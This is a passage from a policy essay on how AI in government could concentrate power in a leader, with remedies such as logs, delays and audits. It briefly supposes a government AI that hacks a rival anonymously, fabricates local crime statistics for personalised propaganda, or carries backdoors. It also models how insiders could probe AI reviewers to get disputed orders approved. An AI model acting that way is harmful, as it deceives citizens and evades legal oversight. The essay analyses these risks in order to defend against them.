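| Several suppliers | One company's refusal or failure does less damage | Companies that may share the same limits |
| An open-weight model on its own computers | Nobody can withdraw the model | Chips, skilled staff and whatever the developer trained into it |
| Its own model | It chooses the training | Chips, skilled staff and a great deal of money |

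Using several suppliers is the cheapest of these. But a second contract is useful only if the ministry has already tested the second model on its own work. Otherwise it will discover the differences between the models during a crisis, when they would do the most harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably good enough for most paperwork. A ministry could train such a model further so that it refuses fewer requests, but that would remove one of the few outside checks on what a leader does with it.

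The appeals court's reasoning in the Anthropic case applies to every outside supplier. If a company can constrain the government just by training a model, a government that switches to a competitor still has to trust a company. To avoid the problem, it would have to train its own model, and few states could build one as good as the best. A leader whose government did so would still depend on its engineers, who might understand the system much better than he did. He could dismiss them, but he would need others who could take over.

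### Telling the outcomes apart

The three main possibilities are that AI makes the leader stronger, leaves him a leader in name only, or leaves him sharing power with suppliers. These could look alike from outside. A president might approve 98 percent of his AI system's drafts because it has learned his wishes very well, or because he has stopped reading them.

| What to watch | Stronger leader | Leader in name only | Power shared with suppliers |
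|---|---|---|---|
| The leader reverses a policy | Decisions change quickly | Old decisions continue | Decisions change if the supplier's terms allow it |
| A supplier updates its model | Staff catch unwanted changes | Decisions change and the leader doesn't notice | Both sides negotiate the changes |
| A supplier forbids a use | The state soon does it another way | The leader may never hear of it | The use stops, or both sides compromise |

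Staff could also plant, say, 50 test documents in the files, such as a credible warning that a proposed tariff would close a particular factory, and count how many reached the leader. If 45 did, the system would probably be passing on most of what he needed, but if only five did, he would be deciding without most of the relevant information, however confident he felt. The staff would have to withdraw the false warnings before he acted on them.

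*The Digital Gorilla* proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and companies. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) claim only that these systems make consequential decisions with little human involvement, not that they are conscious. Their proposal is a useful reminder to look for effects that neither the leader nor the supplier intended. It could also make it too easy to blame the system for choices that identifiable people made, such as the decision by Robodebt officials to keep using a faulty method.

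The public evidence covers only part of the table. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the American government can punish a supplier severely but can't quickly replace its model. In the short run, the two seem to share power, with the government in the stronger position as long as other companies offer similar models. There is much less evidence about whether leaders are losing control to the AI systems they already use. Governments could run the planted-document test now, but leaders have little reason to publish a result showing that they are not in control.

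## What legislatures, courts and citizens could lose, and what could protect them

The fifth premise is that legislatures, courts and voters would not offset the gains of a leader who kept control of both the AI systems and their suppliers. They can still do so in some cases, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down the emergency tariffs. But the president had announced those tariffs publicly under his own name, and they stayed in force for months before the Court ruled. AI could make government action faster and harder to trace, and make governments less dependent on people who might object.

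### Acting before a court can respond

Courts protect people best when they can stop an unlawful act before it does harm. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems could act so quickly and in such close coordination that judges could not intervene in time. People could then seek a remedy only after the harm was done. Such remedies are harder to get, especially from the federal government, and may not repair the damage.

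If an agency used AI to cancel 1,000 visas an hour and lawyers needed three days to obtain a court order, the agency would have cancelled 72,000 visas by then. Officials cancelling 100 a day would have cancelled 300. The court could order the agency to restore all 72,000, but some holders would already have lost a job or left the country.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises the question of whether Australia's constitution allows a government to delegate core functions to AI agents that nobody can meaningfully oversee. The answer is uncertain because the constitution is based on the assumption that governments delegate their functions to people, and AI agents can act too quickly and too often for an accountable official to review each act.

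Speed can also help undo harm. The customs system for tariff refunds validated claims for tens of millions of entries in about six months, and an AI system that cancelled 72,000 visas in three days could restore them just as fast. It would have to follow a court's order to do so, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply with such orders automatically. A simpler protection is a compulsory delay between a decision and its effect, such as 14 days, which would give courts the same time to respond however fast the software worked. The law would need exceptions for real emergencies, but a leader could overuse them.

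### Finding the person responsible

People also need to know whom to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a government AI system that hacks a rival politician without revealing whom it works for. Most civilian instruments are harder to use anonymously, because a tariff or permit has force only if people recognise the government's authority behind it.

The person who made the decision may still be impossible to identify. A letter refusing a tariff exemption carries the department's name, but it may not show whether a minister asked for the refusal, a programmer changed a threshold or the model made a mistake. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls the ability to identify the responsible official or institution "responsibility scrutability", and argues that without it nobody can properly contest or punish what a government does.

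Governments could register every AI agent under the name of an official responsible for it. This would work well for ordinary mistakes but less well against deliberate abuse, because a minister could use an unregistered agent or let the registered official take the blame for an instruction they never saw.

### Governments that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes and staff the ministries and the army. This need has encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats had to educate people if they wanted a productive workforce, which the paper counts among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. The paper suggests that a government's need for its citizens may give them more influence over it than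 elections do, although elections are more visible.

The main comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. Their governments have less reason to consult the people and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI did most of the work in an economy, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

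Suppose workers provide $80 of every $100 that a government collects. A strike that stops half of their work costs the government $40. If AI takes over most jobs and workers provide only $10, the same strike costs the government $5, and it can afford to wait until the strikers give up.

The comparison with oil states is inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, even with large oil revenues. Retired people can't strike, but politicians court them because they vote. Voting could still give citizens influence after their labour loses much of its value, as long as elections decide who governs.

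Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Their prediction concerns an economy much more automated than today's. If it is right, voters may not notice the change in time. Public services could improve and crime could fall while citizens lost influence, so few people would have an immediate reason to complain.

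### Why concentrated power might last

Bad governments have usually ended eventually, through elections, revolts, the deaths of leaders or foreign pressure. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how AI could weaken several of these checks. Uprisings would have little effect if machines did the policing as well as the work. AI systems that ran a government could keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator died. And if one state came to dominate all the others, no foreign rival could threaten its rulers.

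The argument about dead leaders also assumes that their successors could not change the AI systems' values, or would not want to. Those successors would have their own aims and a strong reason to retrain the systems. The argument about foreign rivals requires worldwide dominance, which a state could fail to achieve even with the best AI.

A leader could entrench himself in a more ordinary way using only civilian instruments. Companies that funded the opposition could lose their tariff exemptions, and newspaper owners could face repeated tax audits. The opposition would then enter the next election with less money and less coverage. If it lost, the leader would have four more years to do the same.

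Hadshar also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Competition between AI companies could put similar models in many hands. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a tiny group took control. That gives them good reason to cooperate against it, but they would first have to understand what was happening.

### Government messages at scale

AI could make that understanding harder to reach. The First Amendment limits the American government's power to suppress private speech, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not restrict the government's own speech. Officials can promote a policy as often as they like, though until now sending more messages has required more staff. Rozenshtein argues that AI removes this practical limit and that existing case law provides no other limit.

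He imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. A government system tells a worried parent in Ohio that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, and cites fake local crime statistics. It tells the law student next door that the investigation undermines due process. The system tests which versions work best, persuades social media companies to show fewer reports of the hearings, and publishes millions of messages that drown out private critics.

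His main real-world example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to leaked documents, its "Smart Propaganda System" monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies that are meant to look authentic. The documents are good evidence that someone has built such a system, but much weaker evidence that it persuades many people.

AI has changed people's opinions in experiments, but the participants had agreed to chat with it. A government that sends unsolicited messages has a harder task, because people have limited time to read, many distrust official sources, and the opposition can use AI too. The government's real advantages would come from hiding that it wrote the messages or using tax and benefit records to decide what to tell each person. Congress could forbid both by statute, because the government speech doctrine removes only the constitutional limit. Pressuring social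 media companies is also legally riskier than the scenario suggests, since the Supreme Court has held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech.

### Rules that the next government inherits

Governments usually respond to worries about AI by adding rules, records and reviews. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to argue that these can help a later government with worse intentions. The model has three stages:

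1. Legislatures and earlier governments set up slow-changing safeguards, such as independent reviewers and courts that can reverse a decision.
2. Institutions acting in good faith, but under pressure to modernise, choose how much official work to route through AI and how far to standardise the checks on it.
3. A new leader inherits the system. With some probability this leader is an autocrat, who wants to weaken the limits on his power without having his actions detected or reversed.

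Some actions are clearly lawful or clearly unlawful, but many are open to dispute. The inherited procedure either passes an action or flags it to be delayed, revised or blocked. Peterson calls the boundary between these two outcomes the "alignment surface".

An autocrat could break the law openly, or he could revise a disputed order until an AI reviewer approves it. Suppose he wants to audit the opposition's donors. The reviewer flags a first draft that selects companies by their political donations, then a second that selects particular industries without giving a reason. It approves a third that selects companies with "complex ownership" in certain districts, and other agencies can now use the same wording. With human reviewers, he would have had to persuade many people, who might have given inconsistent answers or talked to a journalist.

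Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one has only a small chance. Suppose 1 percent of drafts would pass and do serious damage, and half of those would survive legal challenge long enough to matter. Each attempt then has a 0.5 percent chance of success. If the leader makes 20 independent attempts in each of ten agencies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

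Each of Peterson's three safeguards changes one of these numbers. If access controls limited the leader to five attempts per agency, the chance would fall to 22 percent. Faster courts that let only one harmful action in ten survive would cut it to 18 percent. Separating the people who review drafts from those who carry out policy would make it harder to turn the feedback into a working plan. If this halved the share of drafts that pass and do damage, the chance would be 39 percent.

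### When more standardisation becomes dangerous

Standardised checks also make open lawbreaking easier to detect, so their overall effect can go either way. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that an autocrat succeeds is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × e^(−μ), with μ = μ₀ + η*xs*.

Here *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. The share of official work that goes through AI is *x*, and *s* is how standardised the checks are, from 0 to 1. η is how easily insiders can exploit a standardised system, and μ₀ covers the risk that would exist without one. With invented values of 0.1 for μ₀ and 0.8 for η*x*, the results might be:

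| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 39% | 58% |
| 1 | 20% | 59% | 67% |

Standardisation lowers the total risk at first because it prevents a lot of open abuse. Past the halfway point, it prevents little more, while abuse within the rules keeps getting easier, so the total risk rises again.

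Agencies may automate past the safest point without meaning to. Suppose an office has 100,000 cases and enough staff to recheck 10,000. If the AI is unsure about 20 percent of the cases it handles and staff must recheck those, the office can give it only 50,000. To give it all 100,000, the office has to cut the unsure share to 10 percent, often by adding fixed rules. More automation therefore tends to bring more standardisation. A later democratic government may undo only part of this, because its services already depend on the system and rebuilding is expensive.

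The model shows that the argument is consistent, but it contains no data about real governments. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that stable rules leave plenty of disputed cases to exploit, but clearer rules could settle many of those cases. Peterson accepts that if the number of disputed cases fell fast enough, the danger from standardisation would disappear.

Researchers could test Peterson's prediction that, after a change of government, actions that pass review but remain publicly contested should be more common where AI-based procedures cover more decisions and insiders can try out drafts quickly. The model also has a practical implication that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Records that outside auditors can read reduce the risk and never increase it, whereas instant feedback for political appointees can increase it. A government can therefore provide the records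 without providing the feedback.

### The democratic case for central control

A leader's control over officials, which much of this discussion treats as a danger, can also be defended as democratic, because voters choose the leader but not the analyst who delays his policy. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* sets out this argument for independent commissions. If the president can dismiss commissioners who depart from his agenda, their agencies come under his control, and so arguably under the voters' control.

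Rozenshtein extends this to AI to show where the Supreme Court's argument leads. The Court has stressed that the whole nation elects only the president and vice president. If that is why the president should oversee how officials carry out the law, a system that applied his preferences to millions of decisions would be the most democratically accountable way to govern. Rozenshtein thinks the Court's argument is poor, but many voters do want the government to do what the winning candidate promised.

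Central control might also produce a more capable government. Caputo describes a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. A president who promised cleaner air could spend most of a term changing that one number. AI could do much of the reading and drafting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that replacing officials with AI could also reduce low-level corruption.

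The democratic argument is much stronger for general policies than for individual cases. An election can show that voters want stricter air rules or higher tariffs, but not that they want one cheese importer to pay a duty and its rival to be exempt. A legislature could therefore let the leader set the policy for an AI system but forbid him from giving it instructions about named people or companies. Voters also elect Congress, so a president who uses AI to carry out a statute has a better democratic claim than one who uses it to get around the statute.

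### What friction is worth

Rozenshtein suggests that delay, professional independence and dissent among experts may prevent tyranny, although supporters of strong presidential control treat them as defects. Delay can also protect people from honest mistakes by giving them time to notice and reply.

Giving people notice before stopping their benefits costs money. Suppose an AI system proposes to stop 10,000 benefit payments, and 1,000 of the proposals are wrong. With two weeks' notice, 600 of the people wrongly selected correct the mistake before losing any money. But the government also spends two more weeks paying the 9,000 people who were not entitled to benefits. At $500 each, that costs $4.5 million, or $7,500 for each person protected. The notice may still be worthwhile if those people would otherwise have missed their rent, but it would be harder to justify if the system made fewer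 mistakes.

Slowing decisions down is more useful when the government is about to harm someone. An office could use AI to approve a permit within an hour, but refuse one only after an official had read the applicant's reply to the proposed refusal. Quick approvals could still hide favouritism, so the office would need to publish them. These rules would keep much of AI's speed without letting a leader punish thousands of people overnight.

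### Approval, expiry and inspection

Rozenshtein lists several reforms for the United States but is less confident about them than about his diagnosis. Congress could require the executive to get congressional authorisation before deploying highly capable AI. The president could veto that law and, if it passed, would interpret it. Reviewing the 445 uses that agencies classified as high-impact in the last inventory would also take 890 hours at two hours each, and developers keep updating their models.

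Caputo proposes reducing the repeated work by requiring a new public process only when an update to an agency's AI amounts to amending the rule that the AI applies. Making a benefits system faster would not require one, but changing who qualifies would. Somebody must still decide which updates count, and agencies have an interest in that decision. In April 2026, agencies had to make certain high-impact uses of AI meet minimum safeguards or stop them. FedScoop reported that around that time several agencies changed their AI inventories, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of these changes may have been honest corrections, but they show how an agency could avoid a safeguard by relabelling its software.

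A law could make emergency powers expire after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renewed them. More than 40 national emergencies were in effect when Rozenshtein spoke in 2025, and he fears that constant AI-assisted attacks could justify many more. The president might even use their own AI systems to judge how serious the threats were. The 150-day tariff expired in July 2026, but the administration imposed new tariffs under another law the same day. To be effective, an expiry rule would have to stop a president from reviving the same measure under a different statute and cover any surveillance system that agencies had built during the emergency.

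An independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to classified systems, could find abuses that outsiders can't see. Rozenshtein worries that the inspector might grow too close to the agencies. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may also struggle to protect an inspector inside the executive branch from dismissal. Congress could give more of the work to its own Government Accountability Office, which would be safer from the president but might have more trouble getting the records.

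### Logs and purchasing conditions

Courts can often review a technical decision without knowing whether it was correct. They check that the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence, as *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes. Since a model can write good reasons for almost any outcome, judges would learn more from a log of the system's inputs, instructions and version.

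Caputo wants agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and changes. Courts would then defer to an agency only if it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so oversight work would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

Secrecy is the main difficulty, because the executive can classify a system or use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, though it would have trouble justifying such secrecy for an ordinary permit office. Peterson's model implies that published tests have another weakness, since officials who know exactly what an audit measures can design an abuse that it misses. Auditors could keep some test cases secret and change them regularly, but still publish the results.

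Congress could also attach conditions to funding for AI purchases, such as independent audits or a ban on using a system for tasks Congress has not approved. This would let Congress influence a system's design before the system becomes essential. But the government may exempt anything it connects with national security, and conditions on suppliers have little effect when an agency downloads an open model, as the Department of Government Efficiency did with Llama 2. Congress would have to restrict how agencies use AI as well as how they buy it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that officials need a way to check that a purchased system has no backdoor that would make it act lawlessly under certain conditions.

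Law-following AI could support all of these measures, but it has the weaknesses of any rule that depends on who interprets the law.

### What countries have enacted

By late 2026 governments had mostly adopted rules about disclosure and assessment. Peterson cites the Canadian, British, Dutch and European measures below as examples of the compliance systems in the model.

| Place | Measure | Main limit |
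|---|---|---|
| United States | Yearly public lists of federal AI uses, and minimum safeguards for high-impact ones | Agencies apply the high-impact label themselves |
| Canada | Directive on automated decision-making | The executive can change it |
| United Kingdom | Standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms | Aims at transparency, not approval |
| Netherlands | Public register of government algorithms | Aims at transparency, not approval |
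| European Union | AI Act, with duties for high-risk systems | High-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Australia | A parliamentary committee has recommended a risk-based framework | Not yet law |

The European delay comes from a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Australian committee's calls for transparency, accountability, human oversight and continued monitoring are still only recommendations.

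None of these measures requires a legislature to approve a ministry's AI system before the ministry uses it. Most would help outsiders find a badly designed system, but they would help less against a leader who used a well-designed one to favour his friends, especially if each decision fell within officials' lawful discretion.

The American lists of government AI uses have a firmer legal basis than most. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the *AI in Government Act of 2020*, and the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the *Advancing American AI Act*, so a future president could not simply cancel them by order. But the lists provide little detail, and sources disagree even about how fast the number of uses is growing. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a one-year increase of 105 percent, while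 *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives 70 percent. If legislators can't establish how many systems existed a year ago, they will find it much harder to learn what each one does.

### Whether the checking bodies gain as much

Caputo makes the best case that AI could strengthen oversight. Earlier technologies helped agencies do more complicated work, but courts and legislators still needed scarce experts to understand it. AI can read the material for them. A congressional committee with six staff could ask an AI which of 700,000 comments raised a health risk that the agency never answered, and then check the relevant pages. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports that some federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions.

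AI tools could also make judges less deferential to the executive. Courts have often deferred because the executive's experts knew more. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether that reason would still hold if AI gave courts and Congress comparable expertise. If it no longer held, agencies would have to persuade judges who could quickly test their calculations.

Courts can use AI to speed up only some of their work. Suppose a judge spends 30 hours reading for each case and 10 hours on hearings and deliberation. If AI cuts the reading to 3 hours, each case takes 13 hours instead of 40, and the judge can decide about three times as many. If a government agency uses AI to make ten times as many decisions, and people challenge the same share of them, the court still falls behind. AI could also help more people write good complaints, which would help them individually but lengthen the queue. Class actions,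 like the one over Robodebt, and audits of whole systems would reduce this problem.

Congress is at a disadvantage to the executive. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the executive has a single head and far more tasks for AI to do, whereas Congress has hundreds of members who disagree and often put party before institution. AI could draft a bill in minutes, but that would not make the president's party more willing to pass it. Rozenshtein suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on technical questions, but accepts that members who understand AI perfectly may still defer to the president.

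AI would therefore probably improve oversight bodies' understanding far more than their access to information or their power to act. Unequal access to models could limit even that understanding. When the best AI is too dangerous to release widely, Hadshar recommends sharing it with Congress and auditors. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could send automatic updates to congressional committees, or whether separate AI auditors could inspect those systems without revealing secrets.

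Opposition legislators usually have the strongest reason to use such tools, but they often have the least power to demand documents. Congress could give the minority party on each committee its own right to inspect the logs of government AI systems. A president's allies could then no longer prevent an investigation just by declining to request the records, although they could still block laws to address what it found.
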